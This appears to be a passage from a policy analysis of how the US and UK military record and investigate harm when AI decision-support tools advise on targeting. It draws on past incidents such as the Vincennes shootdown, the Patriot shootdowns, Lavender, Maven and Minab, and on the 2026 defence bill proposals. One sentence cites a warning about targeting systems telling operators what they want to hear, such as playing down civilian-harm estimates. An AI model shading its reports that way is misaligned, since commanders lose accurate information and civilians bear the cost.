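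The department's policy on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, was last reissued in January 2023. It governs weapons that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, and semi-autonomous weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected. Semi-autonomous weapons include those that find possible targets and point them out to the operator. Software that does the same for a targeting cell falls outside the directive because it is not part of a weapon.

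Rosen and Anderson-Samways attribute the lack of attention to decision support to an assumption that it preserves human judgment, since it shapes decisions about force without carrying them out. They dispute that assumption. By the time an analyst sees the ranked list, the system has already selected the buildings on it and the evidence to show. Under time pressure, the analyst may have no independent way to check either. They also warn of systems that give operators the answers they want, for example by playing down an estimate of civilian harm that would complicate the mission.

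One proposal would extend the directive to decision support and require a named person accountable for each engagement, careful human review of every target at each stage, and records that let others audit the system's output. The records would help investigators most. But the directive mainly governs how the department designs, tests and approves weapons, so adding decision support to its scope would not alone create a duty to report harm.

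Many officers would answer that no such extension is needed, because a person still approves every strike. Commanders have always relied on fallible advice from scouts, informants and intelligence staff, and they remain responsible for how they use it. Instruction 3000.17 takes this position in general terms, stating that combatant commanders "always retain the ultimate authority and accountability" for their operations. Singling out software could weaken that responsibility by giving an officer something else to blame. It would also be hard to define which software counts, since even a spreadsheet that sorts targets by distance is a kind of decision support.

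This argument is persuasive about who should answer for a bad strike, but it is a much weaker reason for leaving the system out of the record. If a human informant gives false information, an investigator can ask who the informant was and look for other strikes based on the same source. A model may advise many targeting cells at once and make the same mistake in each. Holding one commander responsible does not warn the other cells, and recording that the model recommended the target would not reduce the commander's responsibility.

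### The Pentagon's responsible-AI office

The Responsible AI Division of the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would be a natural place to collect reports about bad recommendations, but it is understaffed. GAO found in a report of 14 October 2026 that the division had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still incomplete.

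A council meant to coordinate this work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials told GAO that other tasks had taken priority, including guidance on generative AI. GAO recommended that the department address the division's staffing needs and give the council a formal charter.

A division with three staff could not read and follow up reports from every command that uses AI, even if a rule required commands to send them. The unfinished plans do not prove that the systems in use are unsafe, since the units that buy and operate them also test them.

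The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes a new team that must write standards for the performance, testing and security of AI models, and a security policy for all the AI the department uses. None of the provisions it describes creates a duty to report harm from AI advice. The testing standards could still help investigators, who could compare a model that had contributed to a bad strike with a stated level of performance.

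### Britain's air safety reports and AI policy

British military aviation has a reporting system much closer to the civil one. Its regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, requires people to report air safety occurrences, including near misses, on a standard form that goes into a shared database. A crew that received a false warning and ignored it could report the warning as a hazard, even though nothing was damaged. In the United States, the department-wide instruction would leave such reports to the crew's own service.

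The UK Airprox Board reviews near collisions in British airspace, considering military and civil cases together. To file a report, a pilot or controller need only believe that the distance between the aircraft may have compromised safety. If an RAF jet and an airliner come too close after a controller accepts bad advice from software, the board can examine both crews' accounts.

The Ministry of Defence's *JSP 375 Chapter 16* sets rules for notifying and reporting safety occurrences in defence more widely and includes a severity scale. Like the American mishap system, these schemes are meant to prevent accidents. They are a poor fit for a strike that goes as planned but hits the wrong building, because a drone that lands normally after such a strike has had no air safety problem in the usual sense.

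The ministry also has a policy for AI, JSP 936, published in November 2024. It applies to AI throughout defence, whether or not it is part of a weapon, so it covers decision support that Directive 3000.09 leaves out. Each part of the ministry must have a senior officer responsible for its use of AI, and teams must assess a system's risks throughout its life. The policy mainly controls how the ministry develops, approves and uses AI, and relies on existing safety systems for reporting occurrences. A British analyst who caught a dangerous recommendation from a targeting tool could raise it with the people responsible for the tool, but would have no obvious equivalent of the pilot's air safety report.

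## What have investigations found about machine advice in military accidents and strikes?

In the older accidents, official inquiries established much of what the machine had shown the crew, though they often blamed people first and the design of the equipment later. Much less is public about the machine's part in recent airstrikes, and most of the details come from journalists. In one case, the US military told them it could not tell whether AI had helped choose the target. American forces have no general duty to record that a system made a recommendation, so an investigator can follow the rules and still leave the recommendation out of the report.

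The older systems ran conventional software and could control weapons or machinery as well as display information. They are relevant because soldiers and sailors made fatal decisions based on what they thought the equipment was showing.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was in Iranian waters in the Strait of Hormuz, where it had gone to investigate reports of speedboats attacking merchant ships. Its crew mistook Iran Air Flight 655, which was climbing out of Iran, for an F-14 fighter. The captain decided to fire about four minutes after the aircraft appeared on radar. Two missiles destroyed it, killing all 290 people on board.

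The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft, helps classify them and matches weapons to targets. According to *Machine Failing*, a study of how software contributes to military accidents, Aegis correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing, as an airliner would after take-off. Crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship. This was the opposite of automation bias, since relying on the machine's data would have given the crew a good reason to hold fire.

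Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led US Central Command's investigation, could compare the crew's accounts with data the ship had recorded. His investigation found that Aegis had supplied accurate information. The official investigations and congressional hearings identified human error, including the effects of stress, as the main cause. One explanation was "scenario fulfilment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously interpret the evidence to fit that expectation.

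Later researchers paid more attention to the display. Aegis showed an aircraft's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling. To find out, an operator had to compare readings taken at different times and work out the difference mentally, on paper or with a calculator. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built the system, had argued in the 1970s for an indicator showing the rate of change in altitude, but the company did not add one.

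The report that the aircraft was descending has at least two other explanations. An operator may have mistaken the aircraft's distance, which was falling, for its altitude. Or Aegis may have changed the number it used to identify the airliner, then given the old number to an American aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. A sailor who asked about the old number would then have received correct information about the American aircraft instead of the airliner. Captain Kristen Dotterway, who reconstructed the second sequence, blamed the poor interface between the system and its operators.

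None of these explanations requires a malfunction, so a log of software faults could have been empty after 290 deaths.

*Machine Failing* points out that the 153-page investigation report refers to the captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA. That count is crude evidence of neglect, because Fogarty was investigating the shootdown, not the development of Aegis. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also recommended improvements to the displays when he endorsed the report, including a way to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. The official record therefore does address the design, but mainly as something to improve rather than as a cause of the shootdown.

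### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system was involved in three friendly-fire incidents, a quarter of its 12 engagements in the war. On 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the radar with a missile, causing no casualties. About a week after that, a Patriot missile shot down a US Navy F/A-18C and killed its pilot.

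The Tornado case is the clearest example of bad machine advice. The Patriot system classified the returning aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to engage it, and they fired.

The British inquiry, published by the Ministry of Defence in 2004, found that Patriot's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad for the threat in Iraq. The crew's training focused on generic threats and did not prepare them well to identify false alarms. The Tornado's identification equipment, which should have marked it as friendly, had probably failed. The inquiry also concluded that if the soldiers had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

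The soldiers made a commission error, but calling it automation bias would explain little about why they made it. They had very little time, the usual signal from a friendly aircraft was missing, and a real anti-radiation missile could have killed them. Of the official findings discussed here, these give the fullest account of how a machine's wrong advice led to deaths, because they cover the classification, the reasons for it and the crew's response.

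The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance throughout the war and published a short summary in 2005. It found that the technology for telling friend from foe had performed poorly and that operators had been taught to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more control. The identification problem had already appeared in training exercises, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. Pilots also knew about the problem because Patriot radars often locked on to their aircraft. People had already seen the near misses, so more reports would have helped only if someone had acted on them.

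A different problem contributed to the loss of the F/A-18C. When several Patriot radars close together tracked the same aircraft, their signals could create the track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. Operators would have struggled to recognise these "ghost tracks", and developers might not have predicted them.

After the shootdowns, the Army Research Laboratory began a project to examine how alert and disciplined Patriot operators were. The researchers widened it to cover 20 years of the system's development and warned against blaming the operators too much. *Machine Failing* attributes the design problems to a development process in which soldiers tried the system only when it was nearly finished and major changes were too expensive. The paper sets out to support that theory, which fits the known identification problem better than it fits the ghost tracks.

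An earlier Patriot failure produced a simpler finding. In 1991 a battery failed to intercept an Iraqi missile, which hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. Army investigators attributed the failure to a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran. A software patch corrected the error.

### USS John S. McCain, 2017

The destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with an oil tanker near the Strait of Malacca on 21 August 2017, and ten sailors died. Shortly before, the captain had ordered the crew to split steering and speed control between two bridge stations. They accidentally transferred the steering as well as the speed control, and the helmsman believed the ship could no longer steer. When the crew tried to slow down, they reduced power to only one of the two propellers, which helped turn the ship towards the tanker.

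The sailors misunderstood which station was steering the ship and how the controls were set. They were not following bad advice, because the touch-screen system made no recommendations.

The Navy first blamed the crew and its leaders, and the captain later pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. According to *Machine Failing*, the Navy's report treated the software as if it had performed flawlessly, which was true only in the sense that it worked as coded. The Navy's review nevertheless criticised designers for adding automation without considering its effect on operators trained on older equipment.

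The NTSB also investigated, and in its 2019 report it found that the Navy's lack of effective oversight had led to insufficient training and inadequate bridge procedures, and that the design of the touch-screen controls had made operator errors more likely. The Navy then decided to replace touch-screen throttles with physical ones on its destroyers.

The second investigation explained why trained sailors had lost track of their controls, though it did not clear the crew. The NTSB could examine the collision because a civilian ship was involved, but no comparable independent body investigates American airstrikes.

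### Lavender in Gaza

The evidence about Lavender, an Israeli military system, comes mainly from anonymous intelligence officers. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call, two Israeli news outlets, that the army had used it to identify suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Six officers said the system rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and at one stage marked 37,000 people as potential targets.

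According to the officers, the army approved the system's use early in the war even though it had checked a sample of the results and knew that about 10% were wrong. Some of the people wrongly marked had only a loose connection to an armed group, or none. Officers often checked little more than whether the target was a man. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) quotes one officer who spent about 20 seconds on each target and felt like a "stamp of approval".

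The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether a person is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said the output was not a list of people the army could attack. It said analysts had to examine each target independently to verify that the target met the conditions in international law and the army's own rules.

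In both accounts, analysts used software to process information about suspected militants, but the accounts differ on what the software produced and how carefully people checked it. The officers' accounts are detailed and consistent enough to take seriously, though the six officers may not represent every unit or the whole war. The army's description of its rules does not show that analysts followed them.

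If 10% of the 37,000 names were wrong, the system would have marked about 3,700 people incorrectly. This is not an estimate of wrongful deaths, because the army did not attack everyone on the list and the sample's error rate may not have applied to the whole list. An investigator could learn much more by comparing the system's ratings with the time analysts spent on each name, the other evidence they opened and the people the strikes killed. The army does not appear to have published such an inquiry.

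The 20-second reviews may not count as automation bias under Jovchevski and colleagues' definition, because the analysts had so little time to check. If the officers' account is right, commanders had accepted a known error rate and set a pace at which analysts could catch few mistakes. An inquiry into one analyst's decision could miss both choices.

### The van near Barisha, 2019

On 26 October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. During the raid, American aircraft attacked a van on a nearby road, killing Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo and badly injuring their friend Barakat Ahmad Barakat. Barakat said the three were farm workers on their way home from an olive press.

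The AI came from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme begun in 2017 to find objects such as people and vehicles in drone video and other images. Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn* that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in the attack. Shabibi credits this disclosure to *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

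The US military had assessed the allegation of civilian casualties long before that. NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) describes a redacted copy of the assessment, dated 9 June 2020, which NPR obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The assessment concluded that the men had posed a threat because they did not heed warning shots. But the shots landed only about 15 metres in front of the van. NPR calculated that even at 15 miles per hour, the driver would have had two or three seconds to react on an unlit road.

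Other parts of the official account were also weak. A pilot had seen what looked like secondary explosions and took them as a sign of weapons in the van, but the assessment could not establish what had caused them. Its analyst recommended a top-secret annex setting out any intelligence that the men were combatants, but Central Command later found no record that anyone had written one. The military questioned the survivor's account but apparently never contacted him. NPR later reported that the Pentagon was reinvestigating, but according to Shabibi, the Pentagon never released the results.

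NPR's account of the assessment does not mention AI. The redactions could hide a reference to Maven, or the assessors may not have known about the detection or thought it relevant. One could reasonably argue that it was irrelevant, because Maven apparently detected a vehicle that was really there and, on this account, people judged that the men in it were hostile.

The detection still matters to an investigator because it appears to have directed attention to a van that observers had overlooked. It would help to know what the system displayed, how it labelled the van and whether the label influenced anyone's belief that the van was a threat. The evidence suggests that a correct detection can be the first step towards a wrongful attack, though it does not show that AI caused the misidentification. A reporting rule limited to wrong machine output would miss attacks that began with a correct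 detection.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, has tried to compare many strikes at once. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures that Airwars and The Intercept published in November 2026 for the two years on either side of Maven's arrival in Somalia in December 2017.

| Alleged US strikes in Somalia | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
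|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Share of strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, but much of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. The minimum number of civilians killed per strike rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the higher rate accounts for roughly 19 of the 54 additional deaths. A few very deadly strikes could have caused much of that difference.

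Maven may also have contributed to the number of strikes, because one of its aims was to find more targets faster. But the rules for strikes changed in the same year. In March 2017, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Before that, forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would not harm civilians. The administration loosened those requirements and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also came to use private contractors more.

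The rules changed about nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period includes strikes under both the strict and the looser rules. Comparing only those nine months with the period after Maven's arrival would be more informative, though it would involve fewer strikes.

It is also uncertain how much the forces in Somalia used Maven. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that special operators there found the software useless at first and disconnected it. They later found it could sometimes help them detect people and vehicles, although more than half of its detections were wrong. Some of the strikes in the "after" period may therefore not have involved Maven.

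The figures do not show that AI increased civilian harm, and The Intercept acknowledges that other factors contributed. The figures also do not support the claim that Maven made strikes safer. People who worked on the project have argued that better detection would save lives. One of them said it could have prevented the 2021 Kabul drone strike, which killed ten civilians and was carried out without Maven's assistance. That is plausible for an accurate system, but testing the claim would require records of which strikes used Maven and what it detected in each.

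The casualty counts are disputed too. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) reported that Airwars had counted between 71 and 139 civilian deaths in Somalia since 2007, while US Africa Command acknowledged two. The newer comparison has a minimum of 104 for four years alone, so Airwars has evidently added or reclassified cases since 2020.

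Later strikes will be harder to study. DeCamp (2026), in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*, reports that Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025. Outsiders can still count the announced strikes, but they have no official casualty figures to compare with Airwars' counts and no official list of the strikes that used AI.

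### The school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The strike killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). More than 100 of the dead were under 12.

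The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. Amnesty International found from satellite images that the building had once been inside the base's perimeter. A wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. Amnesty blamed the United States for the strike and called it unlawful.

There is also good evidence that American forces used AI widely in the campaign. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Palantir's Maven Smart System helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) counts 13,500 American strikes in Iran and states that Maven supported almost all of them. Maven used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic.

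These reports make it likely that Maven supported the Minab strike in some way, but do not establish that it selected the school or recommended attacking it. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, explains that Maven finds targets and also works out which aircraft with which munitions is closest to each one. Maven could therefore "support" a strike on a target that people had chosen years earlier.

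Critics have nevertheless treated Minab as a warning about AI. Livingstone's article cites a Ukrainian drone developer who thought the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) covers a September hearing in Washington where critics raised concerns about the speed of AI targeting. Those concerns are reasonable, but they are not evidence about what the system did with this building.

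Outdated information is a plausible cause, given the site's history. A target file created before the wall was built could have listed the school as part of the base. If planners copied that old entry into the strike plan without checking it, the error might have happened without any AI. If a model used the same entry and ranked the building as a target, its recommendation would have been wrong even though the software worked properly. A system may also have flagged the change without anyone looking at the alert.

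To tell these possibilities apart, an investigator would need to know when the building was added to the target list, who or what added it, and the date of the latest image anyone examined. The investigator would also need the system's output and the analysts' responses to it. O'Connor reports that, according to former officials, the AI systems in the war largely performed as programmed while the people using them may have been unable to keep up. That assessment covers the whole campaign and would be consistent with a serious failure to check this target.

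### Which strikes used AI?

Even an official inquiry may record little, as the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, shows. On the night of 2 February 2024, American forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. One strike hit a parked car near al-Rawi in the Iraqi town of al-Qaim and killed him. That month, Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that Project Maven had helped identify the targets.

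The US military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi unintentionally and sent his family a letter of condolence. When Airwars and The Independent asked about AI, a spokesperson first said that a comprehensive internal investigation had found "no indication" of its use in the targeting. The spokesperson then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described.

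Airwars treats these statements as an apparent contradiction, but both could be true if the investigation's records did not cover the question. In that case, the absence of any indication would mean very little. In The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026), Jessica Dorsey, a specialist in international law, concludes that the military is not keeping records that would let it trace the intelligence behind a strike. The records may instead exist in classified systems that the spokesperson had not consulted, but the answer would be no more useful to the family.

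Other assessments probably had the same omission. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American civilian-harm assessments, including many of those the military released to The New York Times in 2022, and found that they did not investigate the technology used to select targets. Many of the strikes predate Maven, so their assessments would naturally not mention it, but the newer ones could have.

Recording AI's contribution appears technically possible. Airwars reports that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over much of Maven, created a standard disclosure for intelligence products generated with AI. If that disclosure stayed with the intelligence when it entered a target file, an investigator could find it after a strike, though it would not show whether an analyst had checked the output.

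| Case | The machine's part | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | Showed correct altitudes in a form that was hard to interpret | Military investigation, with later research on the display |
| Patriot and the Tornado | Classified a friendly aircraft as a missile | British inquiry |
| John S. McCain | Had controls that the crew misunderstood | Navy and NTSB investigations |
| Lavender | Disputed | Anonymous officers and the army's reply |
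| Barisha | Reportedly detected the van | A journalist's book, seven years later |
| Al-Rawi | Unknown, though Maven reportedly helped identify that night's targets | An official's interview with Bloomberg |
| Minab | Unknown, though Maven supported most of the campaign | Reporting on the war as a whole |

The difference is partly due to who could get the equipment examined. The Vincennes shootdown was an international crisis, the Tornado's crew were British, and the McCain hit a civilian ship, so in each case a government or an independent investigator had a strong reason to establish what the equipment had done. The families of al-Rawi and the men in the van could not require anyone to examine a targeting system, and Kraus notes that Project Maven has been exempt from journalists' freedom of information requests for years.

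Armed forces have legitimate reasons to keep some of this information secret. An enemy that learned which targets a model had found might work out how to hide from it. That justifies limiting publication, but not leaving the information out of an internal investigation. The British inquiry published useful findings about how Patriot had misclassified the Tornado, even though Patriot was still in service.

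A record of only whether AI was used will become less informative as AI use spreads. If Maven supports nearly every strike, the answer will nearly always be yes. Investigators will need to know what the system recommended, what evidence it displayed and what the analyst did next. Kraus quotes an officer who described agreeing with Maven's conclusions in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." A log of each decision and the time spent on it could help investigators judge whether anyone had checked Maven's conclusions.

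## What would the 2026 proposals in the US Congress change?

A proposal in the House of Representatives would require the Department of Defense to collect reports of AI incidents in one place. It would probably cover a strike that followed a bad AI recommendation, but its wording could allow the argument that a person, not the AI, caused the harm. A companion proposal would bring software that recommends targets under the department's weapons policy. Neither was law on 8 December 2026, the date of a compromise text.

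Both proposals are part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill in which Congress sets defence policy. The House and the Senate write separate versions and then negotiate a single text, changing or dropping many provisions in the process.

### One office for AI incidents

The reporting programme first appeared in May 2026 as section 1501 of a subcommittee draft, the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. It would become a permanent part of the law governing the armed forces, so only Congress could repeal it. Most of the military's current reporting duties are internal policies, which a defense secretary can rewrite or stop funding, as happened to the civilian-harm programme in 2025.

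The department would have to promptly report incidents and vulnerabilities that might cause them. This duty would cover a system's development, testing and purchase as well as its use in operations. The secretary would have to choose an official to receive the reports, put them into a standard form, look for trends and issue alerts.

The draft sets no deadline for a "prompt" report, whereas a friendly-fire notice is due within 48 hours. It also doesn't say who must report, as the law firm Wiley points out in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026). The secretary would have to settle both points. After a bad target recommendation, the duty could fall on the analyst who accepted it, the commander who approved the strike or the office that manages the software, and each knows different things about what happened.

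The official would sort each report by whether it needed a response from the whole department, the programme responsible for the system or a local unit. For department-wide and programme-level problems, the official would coordinate measures such as retesting or restrictions on use. A department-wide problem would also require a written plan of corrective action, and the department would have to confirm that any fixes in the plan were in place before continuing to use the system.

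This could keep a targeting system out of use during a war. The department would have a strong reason to fix a serious fault quickly, but also a reason to call it a programme-level problem, because a system with that kind of problem can stay in use during repairs.

The programme must include a way to obtain and share relevant logs, system data and information about the model. This might have helped after the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi in Iraq, when the military said it had no way of knowing whether AI had helped choose the target. But section 1501 does not require anyone to keep logs, so there may be none to obtain.

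Service members, civilian employees, contractors and subcontractors could report through a protected process. The department could not punish people who reported in good faith "on the basis of that report alone". If an analyst reported having approved a hundred targets without reading them, the department could not punish the analyst for filing the report, but it might still punish the analyst for the approvals. Safety privilege would protect the analyst's account better. The draft protects sensitive, proprietary and classified information, but it does not require the department to withhold the reporter's name. It also restricts only the department, so a subcontractor's engineer would need another law for protection against an employer.

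From 2027 to 2031, the secretary would report to the defence committees each year on the number of reports, how the official had sorted them, the trends and the corrective action. The full committee's version of 15 June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), would also require the secretary to describe each incident that kills or injures members of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force or Space Force, including the system involved, the cause and the corrective action. It has no matching requirement for civilians, so a strike that killed many civilians but harmed no service members might appear only as part of a total.

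### What counts as a "covered AI incident"

Under the May draft, an event is a covered AI incident if an AI system does any of the following:

- causes unintended operational, safety or security harm
- operates outside approved safety, legal or mission guardrails
- materially degrades mission performance or reliability, in real use or in a realistic test
- operates in a way that, under reasonably foreseeable circumstances, "could have resulted in" significant unintended harm of the same kinds.

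The last item is a near-miss test, which the department's mishap instruction lacks.

The draft uses the definition of artificial intelligence in a 2020 law, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions. Software that only recommends therefore counts as AI under the draft, and the department could not exclude it just because a person makes the decision.

But every item in the House definition describes the system's behavior, not the user's. European aviation law, by contrast, requires a report when a pilot dangerously misreads an automation mode, even if the display was correct. If an analyst applied the AI system's correct estimate of civilian harm from a small bomb to a larger one, the analyst's unit could reasonably conclude that the system had done nothing that the definition lists.

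The June version partly recognises this problem by adding "failure modes arising from human-machine teaming" to the risks that the programme is meant to identify. This would support a broad interpretation, but the added text is a statement of purpose and does not itself make any event reportable.

The committee also changed the definition. The guardrails item now includes operating outside "authorized parameters", and the fourth item now covers a system that fails to respond when an operator orders it to disengage. That fits a drone that keeps flying towards a target after its operator tells it to stop, but not a program that ranks targets, which has nothing to disengage from. Near misses remain reportable only if one of the later items in the June list kept the May wording.

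### A strike based on an old picture

In one version of the warehouse strike that killed eleven civilians, the image feed failed and the system used a two-week-old picture without warning the analyst or the commander.

One reading of section 1501 is that the AI system did not "cause" the harm because the commander did. The system put a label and a ranking on a screen, and nobody would have died if the commander had refused. A lawyer for the department could support this reading with section 1513 of the same draft, which deals with systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force. The lawyer could argue that the drafters knew how to describe advice and chose the narrower word "cause" for section 1501.

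The opposite answer is that a death can have more than one cause. American courts usually begin by asking whether the harm would have happened without the alleged cause. If the system had not labelled the warehouse, the analyst would probably never have selected it. A foreseeable later decision by someone else does not normally break the chain of causation, and a recommendation is meant to lead to such a decision.

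The second answer fits the programme better, since its purpose is to find recurring weaknesses, not to decide who is guilty. But an officer, not a judge, will choose whether to report, soon after the strike and perhaps while facing an investigation, and "the commander decided" will be an easy reason not to file. That reason would be harder to use under American medical device law, where it is enough that a device may have been a factor, or under the EU's AI Act, which covers indirect harm. Changing the House text to read "causes or contributes to" would remove most of the difficulty.

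The draft does not define "harm", which raises a smaller doubt. The civilian deaths are a safety harm in any ordinary sense, and nothing limits the definition to American casualties. The deaths were also unintended, although the destruction of the warehouse was intended.

The guardrails item would apply if the department had set a limit on the age of the pictures and the system had exceeded it. Without a limit, it would not apply. A unit that set careful limits could therefore have more incidents to report than a unit that set none.

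It is also arguable whether the item on mission performance would apply. Bombing a building full of civilians plainly damages the mission, but one wrong target among several thousand may not measurably affect the system's reliability, and a reporting officer could decide that the effect was not "material". A feed that had been failing for a month would more clearly have a material effect.

| Item in the definition | The strike kills eleven civilians | A military lawyer stops the strike |
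|---|---|---|
| Causes unintended harm | Yes, unless the commander's approval breaks the connection | No |
| Operates outside guardrails | Only if the department had set a relevant limit | Only if the department had set a relevant limit |
| Materially degrades performance | Arguable | Arguable, but harder to show |
| Could have resulted in significant harm (May draft) | Yes, on the most natural reading | Yes |
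| Fails to obey a disengage command (June version) | No | No |

### Does the near-miss test close the gap?

In its May wording, the test mostly covers systems that only advise. The test depends on what could have happened in reasonably foreseeable circumstances, which include a commander approving a plausible recommendation. The approval is therefore treated as part of the setting in which the system works, whereas under the harm test it could be a rival cause. A system that labels buildings from old pictures without a warning could obviously lead to deaths when people use it as intended.

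The argument that an officer's approval breaks the causal connection is weaker under the near-miss test, because that test depends on how the system operated and does not require anyone to explain a particular death. A lawyer might still argue that "resulted in" requires the same causal connection as "causes", so that approval breaks both.

The test would make the most difference when somebody catches the error. Suppose the military lawyer sees families carrying bedding into the warehouse and stops the strike. No current department-wide rule requires anyone to report the error. Under the May draft, somebody would have to, and the official could check whether other targeting cells were also using old pictures.

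It would do less for errors that nobody recognises. An analyst who wrongly rejects the lawyer's doubts, or never receives any, has no near miss to report. It would also be hard to apply to the misread bomb estimate, because the unit would have to argue that a confusing screen was part of how the system "operates", which is possible but not obvious.

The duty to report vulnerabilities might cover the old picture even without a near-miss test. The House Armed Services Committee's May draft defines a vulnerability as "an exploitable weakness, vulnerability, or systemic issue" that could, among other things, create a safety risk. A system that silently substitutes old pictures has such a systemic issue, so whoever discovered it would have to report it, whether or not a strike had followed. But somebody would first have to realise that one bad target came from a general weakness, and a narrow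 reading of "exploitable" could limit the whole definition to weaknesses that an enemy could use.

### Weapons policy for software that recommends

Section 1513 of the May draft, which deals with the stage before anything has gone wrong, would give the department a year to update its policies, including Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons. The updated policies would have to cover AI systems intended to "support, recommend, or materially influence" operational decisions about using force. The draft's examples are planning, target development, the choice of weapons and recommendations to engage. The updated policies would clearly cover the targeting cell's software, which the directive does not cover now.

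The policies would have to sort systems by factors such as their mission, their degree of autonomy and the consequences of their use. They would then set requirements for each category on approval, testing, training, human intervention and periodic review. They would also have to require "auditability, traceability, and accountability". Investigators need this provision most, because section 1513 could ensure that there are logs for them to access under section 1501.

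The department would keep considerable discretion. Most of the requirements need only be "appropriate", and those on human intervention must be "realistic and combat-effective". The policies must include procedures for fielding a system quickly after its software, model or data changes. The department would not have to suspend current operations while it rewrote the rules. It could also keep Directive 3000.09 for weapons and write a separate, looser policy for decision support.

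The word "intended" might exclude some systems too. Suppose an analyst asks a general-purpose chatbot to summarise intelligence reports about a building, and the summary leaves out a sentence about the families living there. The chatbot has influenced a decision about force, but the department may have bought it for office work.

The section would require the department to report to Congress twice a year until the end of 2032 on which systems and uses it had reviewed, and whether it had approved, restricted or suspended them. It does not create a duty to report harm. In the June version, the policy update is section 1524 and the incident programme is section 1502.

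President Trump's memorandum of June 2026 also ordered a rewrite of Directive 3000.09, so the department may revise it regardless of what Congress does. But a president can withdraw a memorandum, while section 1513 would bind the department until Congress changed it.

Under section 1512 of the May draft, the department would aim to make new AI systems available on its shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. With models changing that often, an investigator might find that the one behind a bad recommendation had already been replaced. The section would also require the department to track each system's versions and performance, so the investigator could still find out which version the targeting cell had been using, if the system ran on one of those platforms.

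The June version also includes a report on the investigation into the attack on the school in Minab, and an independent study of American policy in Somalia that would examine why airstrikes there have increased since January 2025. Neither would create a general reporting duty, but the Minab report could provide some of the missing facts about how the school became a target.

### The Senate's proposals

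The Senate Armed Services Committee reported its own defence bill, *An original bill to authorize appropriations for fiscal year 2027* (U.S. Senate, 2026), on 15 June. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) covered the decision the following month. The committee's proposals include a repository of AI incidents with a clause on near misses, so recording errors that people catch has support in both chambers.

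The Senate bill has separate sections on autonomous weapons policy, human oversight of the use of force, and sourcing requirements for AI outputs. If a recommendation had to include the source and date of the image it was based on, the analyst might have noticed that the warehouse image was two weeks old. The bill also calls for an assessment of how AI affects the skills that service members retain. Airlines raised a similar concern about pilots who no longer calculated landing distances themselves.

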